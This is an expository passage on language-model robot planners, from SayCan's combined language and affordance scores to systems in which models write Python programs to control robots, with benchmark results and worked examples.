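SayCan's prompt puts seventeen worked examples before the person's question. Ahn and colleagues varied the number of examples in a text-only simulator with 50 instructions. With no examples, SayCan planned only 10% of the instructions correctly through to "done", but about half if it didn't have to stop by itself, so the model needed the examples in large part to learn when to stop. One example raised the share of complete, correct plans to 64%, and all seventeen raised it to 88%.

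SayCan adds each chosen skill's description to the language model's prompt whether or not the skill worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the prompt still contains "pick up the sponge", and only the affordance scores, which use a fresh camera image, can reflect the failure. Inner Monologue, a successor, also adds reports of success and failure to the prompt.

### Why multiply the scores

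The robot needs the probability that running a skill will advance the instruction. The skill either succeeds or fails, so

$$p(\text{progress}) = p(\text{success})\,p(\text{progress} \mid \text{success}) + p(\text{failure})\,p(\text{progress} \mid \text{failure}).$$

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second term. They also assume that the language-model score gives the probability that a successful skill was the right one. If $i$ is the instruction and $c_i$ is the event that the robot makes progress on it, this leaves

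$$p(c_i \mid i, s, \ell_\pi) \propto p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i),$$

where, as before, $s$ is the current state, $\ell_\pi$ is the skill's description and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill succeeds. After the first step, the language-model score also depends on the steps already in the list.

Neither assumption is quite true. A failed grasp can knock a can off the counter, which is worse than no progress, and a drawer that opens only halfway is still some progress. The assumption about language-model scores is inexact because several next steps can all be right, but their probabilities as continuations of one text can't add up to more than 1. If someone asks a robot to bring a sponge and throw away an old can, it can start with either job. A model that scores the two first steps equally can give each at most 0.5, although both are certainly right. This puts both at a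 disadvantage against any other candidate on the list, though it doesn't affect the choice between them.

### A spilled drink, step by step

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Skill | Language-model score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
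| go to the table | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| done | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

Using the language-model score alone, the robot would choose "pick up the sponge", and its gripper would close on nothing. When that score is multiplied by the affordance score, "find a sponge" gets the highest combined score. The robot could go to the table just as easily as it could find a sponge, so the language-model score decides between those two skills.

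The robot drives to the sponge, SayCan adds "find a sponge" to the steps, and both sets of scores change.

| Skill | Language-model score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.630 |
| go to the table | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| done | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| find a sponge | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

"Pick up the sponge" now has the highest score by a wide margin. "Find a sponge" scores zero because SayCan has a rule against repeating a skill whose result already holds. In Ahn and colleagues' test on the real robot, SayCan chose the sequence "find a sponge", "pick up the sponge", "bring it to you", "done". This left the person to wipe the table, which is a reasonable interpretation of "can you help?", though the person may have wanted the robot to do the wiping.

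"Done" is not a skill, so no value function can supply its affordance score. Ahn and colleagues fixed the score at 0.1 so that the robot stops when nothing else is feasible. The low score also makes stopping harder, because any skill with an affordance score of 1 beats "done" if its language-model score is more than a tenth of the language-model score for "done". In a test where someone wanted two sodas, this kept the robot from stopping after it had delivered the first.

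The fixed value also means that "done" can get the highest score for opposite reasons. The language model may score it highly because the task looks complete, or every useful skill may have an affordance score near zero because the robot is stuck. SayCan stops the same way in both cases, whereas Firby's RAP system had separate end states for success and for running out of applicable methods.

### Where the affordance scores came from

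Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 skills for a mobile robot with one arm. The skills covered 17 objects and included picking up, placing and rearranging things, opening and closing drawers, and driving to named places. The team trained some controllers by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to copy human demonstrations. Operators used virtual-reality equipment to record 68,000 demonstrations on ten robots over 11 months, and the team added 12,000 successful attempts that the robots had made by themselves. It trained the other controllers by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using software that made the simulated images look more like camera images.

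SayCan used the cloned controllers to move the arm because they succeeded more often. But cloning doesn't produce a value function, so the affordance scores for picking came from reinforcement learning. SayCan therefore predicted whether the reinforcement-learned controller would succeed, then ran the cloned one. The two learned the same skills, and many of the same situations were probably hard for both, but their chances of success could still have differed.

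The raw values also weren't usable as probabilities. For picking, they were generally around 0.2 when the skill was impossible and around 0.5 when it succeeded. The team stretched that range by hand:

$$p_{\text{pick}} = \frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1.}$$

A raw value of 0.35 thus became an affordance score of 0.5.

Ahn and colleagues left most of the 551 skills out of the main planning tests, including knocking things over, which long tasks rarely need, and drawer skills, which were too unreliable. That left picking, going somewhere and placing. Only picking used a learned score, although the system is the best-known example of learned affordance scores. The score for going somewhere depended on distance, and placing always got 1.0 because the language model reliably suggested it only after a pick.

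### Results in two kitchens

The tests used 101 instructions in an office kitchen and in a mock copy of it, where the robot had learned its skills. Three people judged each plan and each execution, which counted as correct if at least two of them agreed that it was.

| Kind of instruction | Number | Mock kitchen: plan | Mock kitchen: execution | Real kitchen: plan | Real kitchen: execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
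| One skill ("let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Vague noun ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Unusual verb ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Different starting states | 11 | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Requests from the public and kitchen users | 15 | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
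| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

Planning carried over to the real kitchen much better than execution did. When an instruction spelled out the steps, the plans were equally good in both kitchens, but the execution success rate fell from 87% to 47% in the real one. Most rows cover 15 instructions, so one instruction changes a rate by about seven percentage points, and small differences between rows mean little.

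The instructions with different starting states test the affordance scores most directly. For instance, the robot might already be at the counter or holding the sponge. Ahn and colleagues attribute most of the planning failures on these instructions to wrong affordance scores. Still, removing the scores lowered planning success across all 101 instructions in the mock kitchen from 84% to 67%.

### Sensitivity to wording

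The list excludes actions the robot can't perform, but the choice among the remaining ones depends on how engineers phrase them. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelled skill name, or "a" where English needs "an", could spoil a score. Too many prompt examples about apples biased the scores towards apples. Errors in the person's request mattered less, because SayCan doesn't have to score the request. Some test instructions contained deliberate typos, such as "throw away the bag of chpis".

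Longer descriptions also tend to score lower, a problem KnowNo avoids by using multiple-choice letters. If every token (a word or part of a word) has a probability of 0.8, a description of three tokens scores 0.51 and one of six scores 0.26. The penalty should be smaller in practice, since "chips" may have a probability close to 1 when it follows "jalapeno".

*Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) reported that its language models gave too much weight to the most recent text. Planners that scored one skill at a time could get stuck in a loop of feasible skills without getting closer to the goal.

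### Looking more than one step ahead

SayCan picks the best next skill without checking whether later skills will still be possible. *SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) adds a third score, the payoff, which estimates how directly an action leads to the end of the task. The payoff model learns from complete correct plans, in which the final action counts as 1, the one before it as a discount factor such as 0.6, and the one before that as $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Actions taken from unrelated plans count as 0. In one grid-world task, a simulated robot can pick up either a red key or a green ball. Both actions are equally feasible, but the payoff score is higher for picking up the ball because the task requires it.

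SayCanPay also searches over plans, usually by extending each of the three best partial plans with six candidate actions and keeping the best three of the resulting 18. With Vicuna as the language model, choosing one action at a time solved 62 of 100 grid-world tasks using the language-model score alone, 81 with the feasibility score added, and 88 with the payoff score as well. Adding search to the feasibility score solved 94, with or without the payoff score. The payoff score did more to shorten plans. On a task that involved putting blocks in bowls, it raised the number of successful plans as short as an expert's from 42 to 56 out of 100. Search roughly doubled the planning time, from about 17 to 35 seconds.

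In SayCanPay, the payoff score tends to favour "done" because it ends every successful plan. Hazra and colleagues therefore also trained the feasibility score to predict whether the preconditions for "done" hold, given the goal and the steps so far. This is closer to a success test than SayCan's fixed score of 0.1, although it uses the text of the plan, not the state of the world.

Text2Motion addresses steps that depend on each other physically. In one of its tasks, a robot has to use a hook to pull a box within reach, and where it grips the hook affects the pull. As an invented example, suppose gripping the middle works 95% of the time, but the pull then has only a 20% chance of success. Gripping the end works 80% of the time, and the pull then has a 90% chance. A robot that considers only the grip will choose the middle, even though the chance of completing both steps is $0.95 \times 0.2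 = 0.19$ with the middle and $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ with the end.

The planner uses learned models to predict the state after each skill, and it chooses grips and positions that maximise the product of the success estimates. The language model first writes several complete skill sequences. If none is predicted to reach the goal, the planner adds one skill using SayCan's product rule and tries again from the predicted state.

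On six tabletop tasks with ten layouts each, Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier language-model planners. On tasks with such dependencies, planners in the style of SayCan completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but finished the whole task at most 20% of the time. They also had an advantage, because they could retry a failed skill, while Text2Motion could adjust its movements but not its sequence of skills.

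The same experiments also gave a reason to keep scoring skills one by one. In some tasks, a box was out of reach, but the text given to the model didn't include this fact. When the model wrote complete plans without step-by-step scoring, the system found no acceptable plan 80% of the time. Scoring each skill as the plan grew produced a plan more than 90% of the time. This scoring required a good deal of prior information, including the position of every relevant object, and each query to the language model took between two and ten seconds.

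### When affordance scores are wrong

A value function can give meaningless scores in situations unlike those in its training data. Lin and colleagues give the example of putting a dish on the table, a skill that can score very high even when the robot isn't holding a dish. They trained several value functions for each skill and rejected the skill if the scores differed too much. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which covers the same planner, explains that planning needs value functions that are accurate about failure as well as success. Training a good controller requires less, because a controller only has to rank the possible movements within one skill. A planner compares different skills, so the size of each score matters.

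SayCanPay shows how much harm a bad score can do. Hazra and colleagues tested the planner on arrangements of blocks and bowls that differed from the training data, for example in colour. Using the language model Flan-T5 and choosing one action at a time, it solved 94 of 100 tasks with the language-model score alone. Adding the learned feasibility score cut this to 26, and then adding the payoff score cut it to 18. But on new grid-world tasks with the same language model, adding the feasibility score raised the number solved from 1 to 28.

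Because the two scores are multiplied, if the right skill's affordance score is wrongly close to zero, the skill won't be chosen, however high its language-model score. Wrongly giving a skill an affordance score of 1 does less damage, since the skill still needs a good language-model score to be chosen.

### The cost of a long list

SayCan scores the description of every available skill at every step, so a ten-step task with all 551 skills would need 5,510 scores. Lists also grow quickly when skills combine objects. For example, 20 objects and 20 places to put them make 400 commands. The simplest fix is to have the model write a few candidates and score only those, as SayCanPay and Lin and colleagues' SayCan-style baseline do.

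*Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) removed the fixed list. The language model writes a command one token at a time, and the system multiplies each token's probability by a score for how well the partial command suits the current scene. "Pick up" scores well if the robot can pick up anything. Once the model adds an object's name, the score drops if that object is out of reach. In a direct comparison, SayCan succeeded 64% of the time and Grounded Decoding 50%, but SayCan used 113.7 times as many tokens. A version of Grounded Decoding that kept several partial commands reached 60% with 4.3 times the tokens of the basic version.

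The score can also measure things other than feasibility, such as safety or a user's preferences. In a task of packing boxes, Huang and colleagues gave a score near zero to commands that mentioned a knife or a red box, which stood in for hazardous objects, and a higher score to objects that the user preferred. Success rose from 11% for a language model without these scores to 79%. Their test on a real kitchen robot was closer to SayCan. An object detector helped the model write a sentence that clarified the request, for example by stating which fruit was available, and the system still chose skills by scoring the fixed list. The share of correct plans rose from 33% to 58% for ambiguous requests and did not change for clear ones.

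### What recent planners use instead

A simpler approach is to describe the scene and the skills in the prompt and let the model write its choice, but Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is often not enough, since a prompt may omit that another block is resting on the one the robot needs, or that a visible object is out of reach. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026) compares where different systems account for such physical constraints. SayCan applies them when selecting a skill, Grounded Decoding applies them while writing a command, and SayPlan checks a finished sequence against a model of the environment.

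*ConceptBot* (2025) keeps SayCan's product rule but replaces the value function with an affordance score computed from properties of the objects involved. Each unfavourable property lowers this score. The system also samples several replies from a language model to score the possible actions. The planner multiplies the two scores and chooses the action with the highest result.

Other systems ask the language model itself to estimate feasibility. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), the model receives an image of the scene and a list of skills, and estimates the probability of success. The prompt includes an instruction not to "anchor on 0.8", presumably because models gave that figure too readily. This estimate requires no robot training, but it is based on a description of the skill rather than the robot's own record of attempts. *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) is closer to Text2Motion, using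 a learned world model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions before the system selects one.

*ADM-Planner* (Xiao, Ji and Feroskhan, 2026) describes a system for robots that collect containers for recycling, which doesn't use an affordance score. The language model is given typed skill signatures, which list each skill's name and the kinds of argument it accepts. The model writes a sequence of calls, and ordinary code rejects any call with an unknown skill, a missing object or an unsuitable collection station. With GPT-5 Mini, the two versions of the system that updated their memory during the task completed all six test missions. These tests compared ways of storing information about the scene, so they don't show whether affordance scores would have helped.

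There is some evidence that checking preconditions improves the choice among plans. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026), a vision-language model wrote 12 candidate plans for each of only 15 scenes. Choosing at random among the plans that passed an initial filter succeeded in 11 scenes (0.73), simple rules such as taking the model's first choice succeeded in 12 (0.80), and methods that used the executor's preconditions succeeded in 13 (0.87). When another model wrote the plans, its first choice succeeded in every scene, and the extra scoring improved only safety, by one scene.

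Designers seem to have moved away from training a value function for every skill, but skills still fail often enough that feasibility matters. *Behavior-Skill* (2026) tested two learned controllers on the individual skills that make up 50 long tasks. Even after further training on those skills, the controllers completed fewer than half on average, and did especially badly at pouring and opening lids. Checking only the skill name and arguments in a call would not rule out a pouring skill that usually spills.

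### Context tests and affordance scores

Classical executives checked feasibility with yes-or-no conditions, such as the test for a magnetic hull in the docking RAP. Hazra and colleagues explicitly connect such conditions to affordances by defining their feasibility score as the probability that an action's preconditions hold.

Replacing a condition with a probability changes which actions the robot can choose. Suppose the language model gives "attach with the magnet" 0.9 and "attach with the gripper" 0.08, on a hull where the magnet has an affordance score of 0.1 and the gripper 1.0. The products are 0.09 and 0.08, so the robot tries the magnet, which a context test would have ruled out. But a context test can use only facts that the programmer thought to name and that the robot has in memory, whereas a value function can respond to anything in the camera image that affected success in training,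 including features nobody had named.

The RAP interpreter also narrowed the choice to the methods filed under the current goal before testing any context, so a robot trying to dock never had to compare docking with fetching a sponge. SayCan has no goal to file skills under, so it scores every available skill at every step and relies on the language model to give the irrelevant ones low scores.

*OpenGo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog controlled through a language model, with a design closer to the older RAP arrangement. Each skill has constraints, such as the terrain it needs and the states in which the robot may start it. The system removes skills whose constraints don't fit the scene before passing the list to the language model. The model then picks from the remaining skills and sets parameters such as speed or distance within fixed limits. The constraints serve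 the same purpose as a RAP's context, and the language model decides which methods serve which goal, as the programmer did for RAPs.

*Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of yes-or-no availability test in a strategy game. New units keep appearing during play, and the researchers considered it too hard to train a network to handle skills for units it had never seen. A household robot has a similar problem when someone brings home an unfamiliar object.

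### Adding skills to the library

Scoring a fixed list can't produce a skill that isn't on it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as a limitation of choosing from predefined skills. But it is easy to make a new skill available to the language model. In SayCan, a new skill needs a description, an affordance function and an example in the prompt. Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills this way and got correct plans for all 21 test requests, with no loss on other instructions. Only 33% of the executions succeeded, mostly because the robot didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. The affordance function couldn't predict these failures because it was a rule that counted every drawer skill as feasible if the robot stood next to the drawer.

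In newer systems, the language model helps extend the library. The planner in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* receives the code of skills extracted from earlier successful runs and indicates whether the task needs a new skill. In OpenGo, a language model writes candidate skills, which must pass code review and simulation tests before they enter the library. After that, their code stays fixed and the model can change only their parameters.

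*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) describes a system that adds a skill only after the existing ones it tries fail too often. A language model splits the instruction into subtasks and matches each one to a learned controller by its text description. The system tries the controller a few times and accepts it if most attempts succeed. Otherwise the model switches to another controller, and if it reaches the limit on switches, the system trains a new one. Each new controller has its own part of the network, and the older parts stay frozen, so learning a new skill can't damage an old one.

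Measuring success avoids relying on badly calibrated predictions, but the robot has to fail to learn that a skill is unsuitable. Failure does little harm in a simulator, but a real arm could break a glass while learning to hang it up, which was one of the tasks Kushawaha and colleagues used. Each of their real tasks also needed 35 human demonstrations, so a robot that discovers a missing skill during a chore can't finish the chore until someone has taught it that skill.

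## Writing the sequence as a program

If a robot's library has no skill for nudging a can to the right, the robot can't follow a request to do so by scoring the skills it has. It could still move the can if it were told to grip it, read the gripper's position, move ten centimetres to the right and let go. In 2022, two systems, Code as Policies and ProgPrompt, had a language model write such instructions as a short Python program. The model writes the whole sequence at once, including the tests that decide which step comes next, and the robot's computer runs it.

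### Code as Policies and ProgPrompt

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses Codex, an OpenAI model trained to complete code. The prompt first lists the functions a program may call, known to roboticists as primitives. Some handle perception, such as `get_pos`, which returns the position of a named object. Others handle motion, such as `put_first_on_second`, which picks up one object and sets it on another. The prompt then gives examples, each consisting of an instruction written as a comment and the Python code that carries it out. It ends with the user's instruction, also written as a comment, and Codex writes the code to carry it out.

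Codex can use everyday knowledge to turn vague phrases into numbers. Given a prompt example that moved a bowl "toward the left" by 0.3, it moved a block "a bit to the right" by 0.1. When asked to repeat a movement "but faster", it doubled the speed.

Codex may also call a function that doesn't exist yet, as it did with `stack_objs_in_order` when the instruction was to stack the blocks in the empty bowl. The software scans each program for undefined functions and has Codex write them, using a separate prompt. It then scans the new functions too, and repeats this until everything is built from primitives. Here one round was enough, because the new function was a loop that called `put_first_on_second` on one pair of objects after another.

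ProgPrompt, which Singh and colleagues introduced the same year, likewise shows the model an interface and some example programs. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports that ProgPrompt completed 34% of tasks in a simulated household with GPT-3 and 40% with Codex, while GPT-3 completed none when it planned in ordinary sentences. The gap was narrower for Code as Policies on long tasks with unfamiliar instructions, where its programs succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote sentences. The sentence planner couldn't express the steps of tasks that depended on geometry.

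### What a loop adds to a list

Suppose someone asks a robot to wipe up a spill, and to speak up if it's still there after five passes. With a few invented primitives, the program might be:

```
# wipe up the spill, and tell me if it's still there after five passes
pick_up("sponge")
passes = 0
while sees("spill") and passes < 5:   # look again before every pass
    wipe(position_of("spill"))        # aim at where the spill is now
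    passes = passes + 1
put_down("sponge", "sink")
if sees("spill"):                     # a last look decides the message
    say("Some of the spill is still there.")
```

A list of skills would have to set the number of wipes in advance. The program determines the number as it runs, aims each wipe at what the camera shows at that moment, and has the robot speak in only one of two outcomes. A planner that chooses one skill at a time could produce the same behaviour, but it would have to call the language model for every wipe and would not be guaranteed to stop at five.

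The program handles only the cases its author thought of. If the sponge falls on the second pass, the arm will keep wiping the table with an empty gripper. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the spill, the loop will end early. A model that looked at the scene after each wipe might notice either problem.

### Convenient to write, hard to analyse

Roboticists in the 1990s faced a similar choice of language. RAPs and PRS were special-purpose languages with a fixed structure, while Gat built ESL on top of Lisp, a full programming language. Gat thought that a full language is convenient because the programmer can use all of its features, but that programs written in one are hard for other software to analyse.

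The spill program shows why. Its `while` line serves the same purpose as a RAP's success clause. 3T's planner could find that clause because it had a fixed place in every RAP, but in the Python program `sees("spill")` appears twice, once to end the loop and once to choose a message, and nothing marks the first as the goal. No general method can even determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

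This matters more when a language model writes the program. An engineer could test an ESL program for weeks before a contest, whereas a model may write a program for a single request and the robot may run it seconds later. Liang and colleagues' software rejects any program that imports other code, uses certain special names or calls Python's commands for running text as code. These checks protect the computer, but they don't prevent the robot's arm from hitting a glass in its path.

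Restricted languages are still in use, mostly as behavior trees and state machines, but they did badly in one comparison. *RHO* (2026) describes coding agents (language models that write, run and repair software by themselves) that develop robot programs in simulation. Li and colleagues report success rates of 70% for Python programs spread over several files, 64% for single-file programs, 34% for behavior trees and 18% for state machines. Different models wrote the trees and state machines, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Restrictions can, however, help a weak model. In another study in the survey, a small model that had to build behavior trees from approved skills solved 30 of 60 tasks, and 50 when it was also given templates for combining the skills.

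### How much of the skill was in the functions

A program that calls `put_first_on_second` leaves the hard part to whoever wrote that function. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by giving 12 models seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, fitting a part onto a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. They ran 100 trials of each task at each level of help.

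If the program has high-level functions available, a single call returns a good grasp for "red cube". With only the most basic functions, the program has to use a vision model to outline the cube in the image, select the depth readings inside the outline and convert them to positions in the room. It then gets candidate grasps from a grasp planner, discards the unsuitable ones, and uses a solver to calculate the joint angles that bring the hand to the right place.

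In the first set of tests, each model had one attempt to write a program. Average success was highest with ready-made functions and exact object positions from the simulator. It fell when the same functions relied on camera images, fell again when Fu and colleagues replaced them with low-level functions, and fell further when they removed the examples of how to use the low-level functions. Only part of the decline came from programs that crashed.

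Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, wrote programs with the same functions. Their programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average, and no model using low-level functions matched that in a single attempt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the people could run and debug their programs first. The human average also seems to exclude restacking, where the human program succeeded only 47% of the time. Including restacking lowers the average to 82.6%.

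Much of what earlier systems appeared to achieve was therefore the work of the people who wrote their functions. They had already decided how to approach an object, which grasps were reliable and how high above a block to let go, so the functions contained part of the task's goal. But good functions weren't enough. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, had to put a red cube on a green one. It had a function for closing the gripper, but its program moved the empty hand above the green cube and opened it. The base model stacked the cubes in 4% of simulated trials. Further training that rewarded working programs raised this to 44%, compared with 73% for the human-written program.

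Ready-made functions also limit what a program can do. In several trials of the wiping task, a model working with low-level functions first had a vision model point to the "brown spill" and outlined the area around that point. If this failed, it searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". A fixed function for finding spills would have had only the fallbacks its designer included.

### Text, images and descriptions as feedback

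Fu and colleagues then let the models write another program after the first one finished, to fix what had gone wrong. The scene stayed as the first program had left it.

Seeing the program's printed output and error messages helped most models. Much as a human programmer would, they added lines that printed the program's estimate of an object's position. In one restacking run, the printed grasp position for the red cube was close to the robot's base and far from the cube. In response, the model wrote a new program that would use the cube's own position instead if this happened again.

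Adding the camera image made results worse than using text alone. Results were better than with either method when a second model described the image in words and, after each program ran, described what had changed. Fu and colleagues suspect that raw images made results worse because models have rarely trained on code paired with pictures of a robot running it.

That may be right, but the second model also did some of the reasoning. Its instructions were to pick out whatever mattered for the task and to judge whether the task was complete. On a real arm, the task was to put a blue cube on a yellow one, but the blue cube was at the bottom of a tower, under the yellow and green cubes. The second model wrote in its description that the robot would have to remove the green cube and then the yellow one. The coding model therefore received a rough plan along with the description, and the experiment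 isn't a clean comparison of words and pictures.

Repeated attempts made up for much of the missing help. Gemini 3 Pro did better with several attempts, low-level functions and image descriptions than it had in one attempt with ready-made functions. Fu and colleagues' full system, CaP-Agent0, added nine helper functions collected from earlier successful programs and combined several candidate programs at every turn. It matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

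### When the model writes the functions itself

These models date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones need much less help. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, little more than a terminal on the robot's computer, some documentation and a few starter scripts. The agent could reach the sensors and motors through ROS 2, the standard software for connecting a robot's parts. It succeeded in 99% of trials on the CaP-X tasks, compared with 68.3% for CaP-Agent0. Its lowest success rate on any of the seven tasks was 94%.

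The agent built most of what the designers had supplied in Fu and colleagues' work. Over 1,500 episodes on these tasks and a second benchmark, it wrote its own measuring programs in 97% of episodes and its own motion-control code in 96%. In half of the episodes, it also ran a program that used sensor readings to adjust or stop a movement. One such program opened a drawer by pulling in short bursts and checking after each one whether the fingers still held the handle and the drawer was still moving. The agent also looked at camera images directly, often after cropping and enlarging them, so the earlier trouble with raw images may not apply to newer models.

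On the peg task, OpenRUA succeeded every time, while earlier coding agents had succeeded at most 9% of the time. Chu and colleagues credit the force readings available through ROS 2, but a better model may have been enough to produce the improvement. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a test of another system, ASPIRE, on the same kind of task. With the same functions available to both models, ASPIRE's success rate rose from 9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 98% with Opus 5.

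Weaker models still depend on what the designer provides. In OpenRUA's setup, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 24% of the time on a set of long tasks, and Opus 5 succeeded 72.5% of the time. On the Embodied Skill Bench benchmark, a library of ready-made skills raised a weak model's score from 11% to 63%, but restricting the strongest model to those skills lowered its score from 92% to 61%. A fixed library can therefore limit a model that is able to write better functions.

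The 99% comes from short tabletop tasks in a simulator whose clock stopped while the model ran. On unfamiliar multi-step kitchen tasks, the same agent succeeded 28% of the time. In 140 of its 413 failures across three benchmarks, the agent ran out of budget while dealing with something the documentation didn't mention, such as a freezer door that swung shut. Another 100 failures were its own mistakes, such as letting go of an object before the arm was in position.

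*Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (Talwar, Nijs et al., 2026) tests a similar approach on a real arm, using Qwen3.8-27B, an open model small enough to run on one workstation. The model could use nine basic operations, including moving the hand, capturing an image and lowering the hand until it touched something. It had to stack cups, fit pegs into a shape sorter and thread rings onto a rod, and it succeeded in 30 of 45 trials. The tasks took between 3.4 and 67.5 minutes. Repeating a task it had just completed, with the objects rearranged, took about half as long.

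In this system, the instructions for stacking a cup were in prose rather than in a function. The researchers had written six guides of roughly 180 to 320 lines, each describing a procedure for one object, with measured values and known pitfalls. The model had to measure the new object and adapt the procedure. Guides are easier to extend than a library of functions, but a person still had to work out the original procedures.

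### Project Fetch

A person can also connect a model to an unfamiliar robot without such guidance. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, two teams of employees with no robotics expertise tried to program it to fetch a beach ball, one with Claude's help and one without. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

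In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The model connected to the robot's camera and its lidar, a laser distance sensor. It also wrote programs for driving the robot by hand, tracking its path and detecting the ball. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took under ten minutes on average over three trials, while the team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Its code ran to about 1,000 lines, a tenth of what the team with Claude had written.

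The model could not make the robot bring the ball back. Its program positioned the robot behind the ball to knock it towards the start, but controlled the pushes poorly. The human teams' programs had also failed to return the ball. People driving the robot by hand had managed it after some practice, by watching where the ball went and adjusting the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so the robot was capable of the task. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do it with more time and supporting software, but they haven't shown this.

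The times compare Claude with beginners, and most of the work was ordinary software engineering. The result suggests that models can now quickly write the interface that a sequencing layer needs, but fetching the ball also depended on correcting the robot's movements while the ball was rolling.

### A program in advance or a decision after each call

A model can also stay involved while the task is under way. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements in a system called URAI. For the first two, one model wrote thirteen tools, each of which carries out a complete movement. The pick-and-place tool, for example, covers the approach, grasp, transfer, release and retreat. In the first arrangement, a second model looked at the scene after each tool finished and chose the next call. In the second, that model inspected the scene, then wrote a single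 program that called the tools and ran without further input from the model. In the third, the model had no such tools and sent the robot's fingertips to one position after another.

Ge and colleagues tested each model five times on each of five simulated tasks: pouring liquid, pouring balls, folding clothes, stacking blocks, and swapping two blocks using an empty mat.

| Model and arrangement | Successes out of 25 | Minutes per attempt | Output tokens per attempt |
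|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, fingertip control | 8 | 17.4 | 32,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, program in advance | 6 | 15.1 | 38,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, decision after each call | 15 | 13.4 | 20,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fingertip control | 4 | 13.8 | 6,900 |
| GPT-6 Astra, program in advance | 6 | 7.0 | 4,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra, decision after each call | 13 | 9.4 | 4,700 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, fingertip control | 4 | 25.0 | 52,800 |
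| Claude Fable 5.1, decision after each call | 13 | 17.4 | 30,400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fingertip control | 2 | 21.4 | 44,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decision after each call | 12 | 20.2 | 40,300 |

For the two models tested in all three arrangements, programs written in advance succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts (24%). Choosing the next step after each call, with the same tools, succeeded in 28 of 50 (56%). In 17 of the 50 matched pairs only the step-by-step attempt succeeded, and in one only the program did. Five attempts per task are too few to draw firm conclusions about single tasks, but the overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

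The programs could take new pictures but couldn't call a vision model to interpret them, whereas those in Code as Policies could use a detector to locate the red block. Some of the gap may therefore come from losing the model's ability to recognise things as well as its decisions.

These programs were also written without trial runs. The models writing them could look at the scene and check a tool's planned path, but the robot didn't move until the final attempt. Programs do much better when they can be tested and revised beforehand. In one study in Li and colleagues' survey, Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs on two real arms, with people resetting the scene up to ten times per task. The finished programs then ran without a model and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, taking between one and just over two minutes on average. *RHO*'s programs, also developed beforehand, succeeded in 490 of 700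 trials on the CaP-X tasks, about the same rate as CaP-Agent0, which consults its models throughout.

At one station with two real robot arms, such practice took about an hour and a half to produce the first success at putting blocks away and about 45 hours to produce the first at pushing a T-shaped block into place. After 240 hours, no program could plug in an Ethernet cable without a model's help during the attempt.

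### Fingertip control against complete tools

Across all four models, the success rate rose from 18% with fingertip control to 53% with a decision after each tool call. Three also finished 1.3 to 1.5 times faster and wrote 1.5 to 1.7 times fewer tokens, because they made three to six movement calls per attempt instead of more than twenty. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took only about 5% less time because it spent longer looking and thinking between movements.

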